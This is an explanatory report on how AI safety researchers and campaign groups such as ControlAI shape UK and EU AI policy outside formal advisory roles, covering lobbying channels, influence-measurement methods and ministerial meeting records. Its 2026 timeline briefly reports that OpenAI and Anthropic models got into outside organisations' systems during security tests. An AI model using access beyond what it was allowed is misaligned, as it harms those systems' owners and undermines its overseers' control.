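# How AI safety researchers influence UK and EU AI policy without holding advisory posts

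## Informal influence and how it can be measured

Since the late 2010s, researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to shape UK and EU rules on it. A few of them hold official posts. A researcher whom a minister appoints to an expert panel on AI receives a written remit, a timetable of meetings and often unpublished drafts, and a department must at least file her advice. A researcher who emails her member of parliament (MP) has none of this. An assistant may read the email, the MP may pass it to a minister, and the minister's office may send a standard reply. If a clause that both researchers wanted appears in a bill, the panel's minutes will record what its member asked for and when, but the researcher who sent the email will struggle to show that it made any difference.

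Most people who work on these dangers are in the position of the email's author. Many belong to the alignment community, which consists of the researchers, companies, non-profits and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI may escape human control. Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. ControlAI, a British non-profit and a prominent member of the community, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities in most fields. Companies fit the definition less well, because a firm can fear a loss of control and also have a financial interest in which rules a government picks.

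A formal advisory role is an appointment by a government or an EU institution to advise it, with a stated remit. An informal channel is any way of reaching policymakers that needs no such appointment. "Informal" describes the person's standing rather than the occasion, so someone who fills in a government's consultation form is using an informal channel.

### The channels

Public commentary is the most open of these channels because nobody in government has to agree to receive it. It includes open letters, newspaper articles, research reports and interviews. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses the term "outside lobbying" for campaigns that try to influence public opinion in the hope that politicians will follow it.

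In a consultation, a government or the European Commission publishes questions that anyone may answer before a deadline. The Commission held one on AI in 2020. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the submissions, which came from businesses, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), research institutes and others. Committee evidence is similar, but it goes to a parliamentary committee, which may also invite the author to answer questions in person.

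A briefing is a meeting in which an outsider explains an issue to a legislator, minister or official, and often makes a request. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025) describes briefings she held with members of the UK and devolved parliaments as a policy adviser at ControlAI. Campaigns can also get many people to email MPs. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 messages using its tools.

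Some outsiders go further and draft bills for legislators to introduce. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the organisation wrote a bill to prohibit superintelligence with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Drafting a bill also lets outsiders choose its definitions. This one defines superintelligence by its capacity to neutralise or get around the UK's authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026), which is much narrower than "smarter than people".

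The last channel is personal networks, which leave the fewest records and often none. For example, a researcher's former colleague may now work in a minister's office, or two people who once had the same funder may meet at a conference.

Some roles are hard to classify as formal or informal. Committee witnesses speak at an official hearing, and the committee publishes a transcript, but they count as informal because they are invited for only one session and have no continuing duty to advise the government. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 involved both kinds of role. It sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots, can comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to chair the drafting had a formal role, while the hundreds of other participants who commented on the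 drafts had no such appointment and so count as informal.

Some commentators later take office. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about a race to build very powerful AI, and two months later the UK government named him chair of its new AI taskforce. The sensible dividing line is the date of appointment, which places his article among the informal channels but excludes his work as chair. The appointment itself is harder to classify, because Dür lists the selection of decision-makers among the ways interest groups exert influence.

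### Where an outsider can enter UK lawmaking

In the UK the government decides most of what becomes law. It often begins with a white paper setting out the policy ministers intend to pursue, and officials usually invite comments on it. Ministers can more easily accept an outsider's request at this stage, because none of them has yet defended the detailed text in public. Government lawyers then draft a bill, and a minister introduces it in the elected House of Commons or the appointed House of Lords.

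Each house debates the bill's principle at second reading and then goes through it clause by clause. At that stage members can propose amendments to the text, and an outsider can draft one for a willing MP or peer. An amendment that ministers oppose rarely passes in the Commons, where the government normally has a majority. The Lords can pass it, but the Commons can then remove it. Members table many amendments that they don't expect to pass because they want the minister to state a position on the record.

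Select committees work alongside this process. They are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both that examine a department or a subject. A committee calls for written evidence, hears witnesses and publishes a report. By convention, the government replies within about two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

A legislator who is not a minister can bring a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, which the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes to a shortage of parliamentary time. Commons rules give government business priority on most days and leave private members' bills a limited number of Fridays, when a handful of opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond brought to the Lords, is typical. The entry for UK Parliament's *Artificial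 Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading on 4 March 2025 and no later stage. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that members often use these bills to raise awareness and put pressure on the government, so the introduction of a bill is weak evidence that a law will follow.

### Where an outsider can enter EU lawmaking

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, and it consults before it proposes. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019), a study of lobbying over EU privacy law, describes the long open consultation as typically the core of the lobbying. For the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it ran from 2009 to 2012. The interval was shorter for the AI Act, with a consultation in 2020 and a proposal in 2021.

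The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each work out a position on the proposal. In Parliament, one member, the rapporteur, steers the text through a committee, and other members (MEPs) table amendments. Outsiders offer wording here too. Ruohonen cites a project called LobbyPlag, which found that MEPs had copied changes to data protection law from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and privacy NGOs. The Council is harder to reach from Brussels alone because its positions start in national ministries, so an outsider may do better in Paris or Berlin.

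Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text in a closed trilogue. Outsiders can't attend, so they depend on a negotiator who will talk to them or on a leaked draft. After the law is adopted, implementing documents such as guidelines, technical standards and codes of practice spell out what it requires day to day. The Commission and standards bodies ask for comments on many of these, so a group that lost in the trilogue can try again. Ruohonen observes that lobbying over the GDPR continued after the regulation took effect.

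The EU process therefore gives researchers more opportunities to influence policy than the British one. Everyone else has those opportunities too, so a clause that has passed through five stages could have come from many different sources.

### Access, agenda-setting and influence

Access means that a policymaker hears the outsider, whether or not anything changes. Agenda-setting means that people in power start to discuss an issue. Influence is a change in policy that would not have happened without the outsider. This last definition follows one by the political scientist Robert Dahl, which Ruohonen cites: A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Influence is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the outsider.

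ControlAI's campaign shows the difference between access, agenda-setting and influence. García Martínez's meetings are evidence of access. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords, which is a claim about agenda-setting. A debate can put strong words on the record without committing ministers to much. In the Lords on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat and to prevent its development on British soil (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Influence would require ministers or Parliament to act differently as a result. The government had declined the group's central request by mid-September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy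 Burnham, to back the Sobel bill, and that the government did not consider it the right approach.

Agenda-setting is a form of influence in its own right, and political scientists have called it the second face of power since the 1960s. *The question of interest group influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) explains that a group has nothing to influence if its issue never reaches the agenda. Dür gives the example of a Commission proposal that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped the text before it was published. An observer who saw only the lack of lobbying might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

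A group can also have influence by preventing a change. Dür points to counteractive lobbying, where a group works to cancel out its opponents' efforts. If a safety group and a trade association push equally hard in opposite directions, the text may stay the same, even though it would have changed if either group had been absent.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Research on interest groups has three standard methods for dealing with this, and Dür reviews the weaknesses of each.

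Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step to test what caused it. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did, whom it met, how the decision-makers responded and what the outcome contained, and then checks rival explanations. Dür's example is a study by Maria Green Cowles, which argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, helped to get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Cowles's grounds were that the Round Table had access to the key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in the decisions, and that its activity coincided with the relaunch of European integration.

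The method tends to miss influence. Closed-door meetings leave gaps in the chain of evidence, and a strict researcher may conclude from a missing document that there was no effect. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists and officials misremember, and both have reasons to distort their accounts. Researchers also disagree about how much effect counts as influence. In another case that Dür discusses, an association of oil companies succeeded in preventing an EU compensation fund for oil pollution, but the study still judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

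Visible effort is also a poor guide to influence. Groups sometimes lobby to attract or satisfy members, and a non-profit that depends on donations has the same incentive to be seen working.

Comparing texts can help trace influence, within limits. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used language models to compare lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They looked for pairs whose views converged and checked the results against indirect signs of a connection, such as retweets and published meetings. The best version of their method scored 0.77 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A match may only mean that an MEP and a lobby group agree, and Suresh and colleagues do not claim that it proves influence.

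A second method is to ask participants which groups had influence. Dür calls the result "attributed influence". Researchers can ask groups to rate themselves or each other, or ask well-placed observers to rate them all. This is easy, and it can pick up channels that leave no documents, such as personal networks. But it measures reputation, and groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Dür reports that in European trade policy, NGOs complained of their own weakness and the power of business, while business lobbyists complained of the power of NGOs. Expert observers do not solve this problem, since they tend to repeat the received view or generalise from one famous case.

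Miotti credits the campaign group ControlAI with prompting debates in the UK Parliament. When Prime Minister Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributed his assessment to conversations with the heads of AI companies and the government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute. Both accounts may be honest, but a campaign has an incentive to claim credit and a prime minister has an incentive to cite official advice, so neither can establish who influenced whom.

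The third method, preference attainment, compares the final text with what each group asked for. It needs no access to private meetings, because influence through any channel should show up in the outcome, and researchers can apply it to many laws at once. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, applied it to the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors and concluded that business was, overall, less successful than citizen groups. Some of the errors should cancel out across many cases, but they can't in a study of one campaign or one act.

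Attainment easily overstates influence, because a group can get what it wanted for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. This is likely in AI policy, where Tallberg and colleagues found that every type of organisation in their sample, including business, supported some mandatory EU rules. When the EU adopted mandatory rules, all of them had in that broad sense attained a preference. Stated demands are also unreliable because, as Dür and De Bièvre point out, bargainers exaggerate, so a group that gets far less than it publicly demanded may be privately content.

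One version of the method compares actors in pairs and rates the one whose position was closer to the final decision as more influential. Dür objects that this penalises extreme positions because it ignores how far each actor shifted the decision. For example, a group that demanded a ban on superintelligence and helped bring about a modest reporting duty would be rated below a company that had asked for the reporting duty from the start.

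### A worked example

Suppose a campaign group asks for five things in an AI bill: (A) compulsory incident reporting, (B) outside testing of the largest models, (C) protection for whistleblowers, (D) an emergency power to order a shutdown and (E) a ban on superintelligence. The government's draft already contains A, B and C. Parliament passes an act with A, B, C and D. The group announces that it won four of its five requests.

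The claim is true, and as a measure of influence it is nearly useless. A better calculation, which Dür takes from work by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, asks how much closer the outcome came to the group's ideal than the starting position was. Count the requests that each text meets, so that the ideal is 5, the draft is 3 and the act is 4:

|5 − 3| − |5 − 4| = 2 − 1 = 1

The group got one of its five requests, and may not have been responsible for that success. If a cyberattack had already persuaded the minister to write a shutdown power, the group did not influence the act.

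The draft can also be the wrong baseline. Officials may have included A, B and C because of the group's consultation response two years earlier, in which case the group may be responsible for all four gains. Or a trade association may have had enough votes to remove B, and the group's briefings prevented it. The group would then deserve credit for B even though that part of the text did not change, and the count would be two. The group's score for the same act could therefore be anything from zero to four, depending on facts that do not appear in the act. If E was the only request the group's founders really cared about, they failed to get what they wanted, whatever the score.

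Choices like this change published results. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that estimates of lobbying success depend on whether they account for the reversion point, the situation that holds if no new decision passes. How researchers account for it matters much less. In the example, the reversion point is existing law, which contains none of the five requests. Compared with existing law, the group ended up four requests better off, as did everyone else who wanted the same four.

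To get further, a researcher would have to find the first version of the bill that contained D, find out who had sent what to the minister before that date, and compare the wording with the group's own paper. She would then ask the group, its opponents and the officials for their accounts, expecting them to differ. Dür recommends this kind of combination because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He admits that it takes more work per case and that there is no rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

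### Timeline, 2018 to November 2026

Timing supported Cowles's case, but it is weaker evidence in AI policy because so many events coincided in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In early September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills against superintelligence in the US and the UK, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* covered a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency shutdown power. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, as The News International reported in *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

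In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP, and Burnham gave his warning to a committee of MPs (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The timing fits a campaigner's view that two years of briefings led to these events, but it also fits a sceptic's view that the summer's security incidents did.

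| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The European Commission appoints a High-Level Expert Group on AI |
| 2020 to April 2021 | The Commission consults the public on AI rules, then proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence warning about extinction |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a trilogue agreement on the AI Act |
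| Late 2024 | ControlAI starts its briefings of UK parliamentarians |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models |
| 8 January 2026 | The House of Lords debates the risks of superintelligence |
| March 2026 | Eleven MPs back a Commons amendment on catastrophic AI risk |
| September 2026 | Alex Sobel introduces the superintelligence bill; the government declines to back it |
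| 18 November 2026 | Ben Lake's Commons debate on regulating advanced AI is announced |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham tells MPs that AI could advance beyond human control |

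## Who gets meetings: lobbying registers and ministerial diaries

Access is easier to document than influence, because governments publish records of some of their ministers' and officials' meetings. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, publishes a quarterly list of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each row gives the minister, the date, the organisation and a few words on the purpose, such as "To discuss AI safety". The list does not include what the organisation asked for or how the minister replied.

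The lists also appear late. DSIT posted the one for January to March 2026 on 3 July, so a meeting in the first week of January did not appear for about six months. Freedom of information requests can produce more detail, but slowly. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Amazon and Meta in July 2024, and in June 2025 DSIT released some of the briefing papers for his meetings with technology firms (DSIT, 2025).

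### Meetings that leave no public record

Departments also publish senior officials' meetings. DSIT (2025) lists, for example, a discussion of risk modelling between Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the company Faculty AI. The official returns omit more junior officials, who draft much of the detail of policy. They also omit MPs and peers outside the government, so they do not record ControlAI's briefings of legislators.

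There is a larger gap in the records for special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers and often decide which people and papers reach them. DSIT publishes the gifts and hospitality advisers receive and their meetings with senior media figures. For July to September 2025, DSIT (2025) lists six advisers with a nil return for each, but the return covers only meetings with the media, so they may have met other people. According to an openDemocracy investigation, an adviser's meeting with a company becomes public only if a minister or senior official was also there, or if someone present chooses to disclose it. A parliamentary committee recommended publishing these meetings, but the previous government rejected the idea.

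Freedom of information requests have shown how much contact the rule can leave undisclosed. Eastern Eye reported that Varun Chandra, chief business adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, discussed regulation and AI investment with senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. Chandra also offered to help the head of Oracle's UK business meet Starmer. Campaigners' meetings can also go undisclosed. ControlAI reports that it has briefed the prime minister's office, and official returns would omit that briefing if only advisers attended.

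The UK Register of Consultant Lobbyists covers even less. It lists people and firms paid to lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for somebody else, along with their clients. openDemocracy notes that UK lobbying law applies only to work on behalf of a client, so a company that sends its own head of policy to lobby a minister need not appear in the register. ControlAI is absent because it lobbies through its own staff.

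The EU Transparency Register is broader, covering companies' own lobbyists, consultancies and non-profits, all of which declare how many people they employ on lobbying. Companies also estimate what they spend on it. According to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), organisations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to provide a lobbying budget since September 2021. They are asked for their total budget and main sources of funding instead. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, therefore declares no lobbying costs, although its entry lists the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

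Lobbyists reported all of these figures themselves, and the EU register does not cover meetings in national capitals, where the Council's positions begin. Some countries have their own registers, including Germany, whose register covers lobbying of both the government and parliament. The Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) shows that this American non-profit, a prominent member of the alignment community, has been on the German register since January 2022.

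### A count of 530 meetings

The fullest attempt to compare AI companies' access in the UK with that of a safety group is an analysis of ControlAI's outreach, which lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. Using ministerial returns and the consultant register for October 2024 to December 2025, they counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings across all departments for the AI industry and its supporters, and about one for ControlAI. DSIT accounted for 314 of the 530, or roughly five a week, while ControlAI had no meetings there. They found 8.7 industry voices at DSIT for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices together.

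Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but their article ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money, and a large gap in access supports that recommendation.

They also concede that the comparison is not like for like. Companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. The campaign began in December 2024, so it had barely started for most of the first quarter in the count. Returns list meetings but not the requests that ministers turned down, so a reader can't tell whether ControlAI tried and failed to see DSIT's ministers or put its effort elsewhere.

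The DSIT figures are inconsistent as given. Dividing 314 by 28 gives 11.2, well above 8.7. If the 314 meetings include the 28, the ratio is still 10.2. A ratio of 8.7 with 28 non-industry voices would require about 244 industry voices, which leaves 42 of the 314 meetings unexplained.

| How to read the 314 meetings | Industry | Non-industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 314 were with industry | 314 | 28 | 11.2 to 1 |
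| The 314 include the 28 | 286 | 28 | 10.2 to 1 |
| 42 of them belong to neither group | 244 | 28 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Those 42 were all non-industry | 244 | 70 | 3.5 to 1 |

The mismatch could come from counting different units. A "voice" may be an organisation, while a meeting is a row in the return, and many rows list several organisations. Kyle's entry for 24 October 2024, for example, lists Google, Meta, Apple, Y Combinator and OpenAI.

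### Checking a sample against the returns

DSIT's return for October to December 2024 lists 49 entries whose stated purposes mention AI (DSIT, 2025). The analysis's total implies an average of 63 a quarter, which looks plausible given this count, especially since some meetings about data centres or investment concerned AI but were listed without the word. ControlAI does not appear in the return.

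The ratio of industry to non-industry entries depends on who counts as industry. Six of the 49 entries are clearly with academics, a university, a learned society or an independent research institute. Another five are with international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. If the remaining 38 all count as industry, they outnumber the first six by about six to one. Adding the international bodies to the non-industry side lowers the ratio to 3.5 to one. The 38 also include the Alliance for IP and the News Media Association, which are industry groups but represent copyright owners in a dispute with AI companies, so they are unlikely to have been lobbying in OpenAI's favour.

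Four meetings that quarter are listed as being about AI safety, none of them with a company. Kyle met the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. His junior minister Feryal Clark met the researchers Rosamund Powell, Nigel Shadbolt and Neil Lawrence separately. Ministers therefore did discuss safety with outside researchers, but mostly not with the alignment community, since none of the four is known mainly for warning that AI could escape human control.

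Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, met the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023, on 7 October 2025 (DSIT, 2026). A week later he discussed regulation and infrastructure with OpenAI. In November he met Mila, a Canadian research institute, about the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. People who share ControlAI's concerns therefore have more access to ministers than its near-absence from the diaries suggests.

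The returns contain clerical errors too. One entry in the 2024 return misspells Anthropic as "Anthopi", so a search for the company's name would miss it, and two entries carry dates several months after the return was published. The return for July to September 2025 (DSIT, 2025) lists four of the minister Chris Bryant's meetings twice. The same return includes Narayan's meetings with Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford. Both are technology investors who have held government roles on AI, so a researcher could reasonably put them in either column.

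A separate count in Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* is consistent with the Forum analysis. It found that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. Baroness Jones, a DSIT minister, rejected the claim that the government listened only to big technology firms. Her diary partly supports her position, because in November 2024 she met the Trades Union Congress, Big Brother Watch, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups about a data bill.

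Companies had several times as many AI meetings as everyone else on any of these readings, but "nearly nine to one" is more precise than the evidence allows. Lgonza and the co-author point out that meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job and does not by itself prove undue influence. The figures also date from Starmer's government. Andy Burnham has since replaced him and, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), promoted Narayan to a new cabinet post for AI in July 2026.

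### Declared spending in Brussels

The technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, according to von Eynern and Schnock in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*. In the first half of 2025, its lobbyists averaged slightly more than one meeting a day with Commission representatives and nearly two a day in the Parliament. Rojas (2026), in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, attributes the spending total to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. The total covers all the industry's lobbying, including on competition law and privacy, so only part of it went on AI.

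According to secondhand reports, the Future of Life Institute's entry in the EU register lists 3.25 full-time staff and spending of €446,619. The whole industry's total is more than 300 times this one non-profit's, though the two sums may come from different years. Since the 2021 rule change, a non-profit's figure may also be a budget rather than an estimate of lobbying costs. The staff number is a safer guide to capacity. Three or four people can follow one law closely, but they would struggle to cover the Commission, the Parliament and 27 national governments at once.

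Von Eynern and Schnock think the spending probably helped produce the Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025, which proposed delaying some of the AI Act's duties and loosening data protection rules. They note that parts of the package matched the demands of large American companies, a result known as preference attainment. They also describe other pressures on the Commission, including slow growth and two influential reports on European competitiveness. The companies did not get everything, because negotiators restored a registration duty for high-risk AI systems that the Commission had wanted to weaken.

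### Companies that employ safety researchers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind complicate any comparison between industry and the alignment community. Both employ researchers who work on keeping AI under control, and the heads of both have publicly warned about AI's dangers. But both companies also sell AI, including to governments, and have far better access than any non-profit.

In November 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, addressed Starmer's cabinet. *The silent coup* (Dunn 2026) bases its account partly on an interview with Simon Case, then the UK's most senior civil servant. Hassabis had briefed Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but he described it to Starmer's ministers as a source of economic growth and faster public services. Case recalled "real enthusiasm" from ministers who had spent their first months in office discovering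 how hard the job was. DSIT's return for that quarter doesn't list the session, although it would more naturally belong in the Cabinet Office's.

Dunn treats the meeting as the moment when the government committed itself to AI, but Hassabis was not the only influence. Starmer had already spoken privately with him, Clifford and Tony Blair, whose institute claimed that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. Ministers facing spending cuts had their own reasons to believe that claim. *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025), by The Citizens, a campaign group critical of the industry, adds that Kyle invited Hassabis to "sense check" AI policy. The group knew of no similar invitation to civil society.

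A company's access may do little for its safety researchers, because the company chooses what to discuss. In this case, Hassabis talked to the cabinet about growth.

Anthropic's message is closer to that of the non-profits. Rojas reports that the company has focused on promoting AI safety and tighter regulation. Kyle met the company in December 2024 and July 2025, and between those meetings the government signed an agreement with it on using AI in public services. If ministers adopt a rule that both Anthropic and a campaign group wanted, these contacts, rather than the group's campaigning, may explain the decision.

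Sunak later took a paid, part-time job with Anthropic as a senior adviser. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs, set conditions on the role in its *Business appointment application* (2025). For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or start contact with it on the company's behalf. He also could not advise on bids for government contracts. He told the committee that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

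The committee found no sign that Anthropic had given Sunak the job as a reward. As prime minister, he had met the company only in groups, including when the heads of AI companies visited Downing Street in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. The committee still thought people could reasonably see the appointment as a route to unfair access. The committee's two-year limits on the role expired in July 2026, but Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office. The appointment is better evidence that Anthropic values political knowledge than that it influenced Sunak's policies in 2023.

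### Who pays for the non-profits

The safety non-profits depend largely on philanthropy, much of it from technology fortunes. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a very large donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded the institute and funds many other groups in the field. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, is a main donor to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic.

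Critics object that a few rich donors can decide which dangers have full-time advocates in London and Brussels. Professional lobbyists then work on extinction risk, while people harmed by a faulty benefits algorithm may have nobody to represent them. Critics also see a conflict of interest, because some of the donors own shares in established AI companies, which strict rules could protect from smaller competitors.

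Supporters usually reply that the non-profits would have little money without these donors, and that companies spend far more on the other side. They also argue that a ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading laboratories most, because those laboratories are trying to build it. That is a good answer for ControlAI, whose main demand is such a ban, but it is weaker for licensing or compulsory testing, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups. Outsiders have trouble checking how far donors shape a group's demands, because UK lobbying law does not require a campaign group to name its funders when it meets a minister.

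## Written evidence: consultations and committee inquiries

A small non-profit that can't get a meeting with a minister can still answer a consultation. Its response then passes through several groups of people, any of whom can ignore it.

Consultations and committee inquiries both start with a call for evidence, but different people handle the replies. In a government consultation, the officials responsible for the proposal read the responses and publish a summary, often in the same document as the ministers' decision. In a parliamentary inquiry, committee members choose which submissions to publish and which people to question in person, and their report cites the evidence in footnotes.

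Consultation responses usually get no further than the summary, in which officials reduce hundreds of answers to a few lines on what most respondents thought. Committee evidence often gets further, because MPs and peers have no proposal of their own to defend and they name the people they quote. But if ministers dislike a committee's recommendation, it gets no further than the government's reply.

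Researchers cannot respond to a consultation until the government opens it. In October 2025, a witness told Parliament's human rights committee that the government was rumoured to have delayed its consultation on a promised AI bill into the new year. According to the UK Parliament transcript, ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness thought this too narrow, though it would have suited the alignment community, which worries most about future systems.

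### The AI white paper, 2023 to 2024

The UK government's March 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own sectors. It rejected a wide-ranging AI law like the EU's, as Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* explains. The consultation on the white paper ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023 and drew 409 written responses. Officials also consulted 364 people through roundtables, workshops and one-to-one meetings, according to RPC's *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation*.

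Ministers kept the original plan, publishing their decision on 6 February 2024 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They accepted that AI would eventually need "binding requirements", but would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", according to Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* (2024).

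A researcher who had asked for binding rules on the most powerful models could count that admission as a partial success. It would be hard to attribute to her response, because the extinction warning of May 2023 appeared while the consultation was still open and the Bletchley summit took place before ministers replied. The government's document names the respondents in one annex and summarises the answers to each question in another. The summaries group respondents together, so a reader can find out that an organisation took part but not what officials thought of its argument.

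The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thanked respondents on the consultation's official web page, *AI regulation* (2023), for contributions that had "informed and strengthened" its framework. Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, saw very little movement from the original proposals. The responses may have improved details, but they did not change the main decision, which was to hold off on a new law. The department's thanks may also have been politeness towards people who had done unpaid work for it.

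Technology companies welcomed the outcome, according to Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws*. Their approval is poor evidence that they influenced the consultation, because the white paper had proposed the same policy before anyone responded. If companies shaped the policy, they probably did so earlier.

### The House of Lords inquiry into large language models

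The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began a separate inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while officials were working through the white paper responses. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. It published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024.

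Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent written evidence. The list of witnesses does not include five British organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Conjecture, ControlAI and Apollo Research. The list has an entry for "EPOCH" but does not make clear whether this is Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

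Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the alignment community's main representative and gave oral evidence. He told peers that large language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said current models lacked abilities such as long-term planning, and he could not say with any certainty that adding them would take more than 20 years. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from these models.

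The committee's view was much closer to Blunsom's. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within a decade. In its summary, it called wider concerns about these risks "exaggerated" and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. It was milder in the detailed chapter, where it put the likelihood above zero, called it a "remote chance", and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

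The inquiry's terms had put Russell at a disadvantage. Peers had asked what the UK should do over the next one to three years, but the danger from superintelligence might take 20 years to arrive. Even an entirely persuasive submission on it could have seemed irrelevant.

Peers treated catastrophic risk separately and took it more seriously. They used the government's scale, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and they were troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. They asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how one could happen. They also called it naive to rely on companies' voluntary promises and recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers to suspend a model's release or order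 its recall.

An alignment organisation would therefore have lost the argument about extinction but got much of what it wanted on testing. Peers nonetheless complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They evidently believed the community's concerns had already reached ministers by another route.

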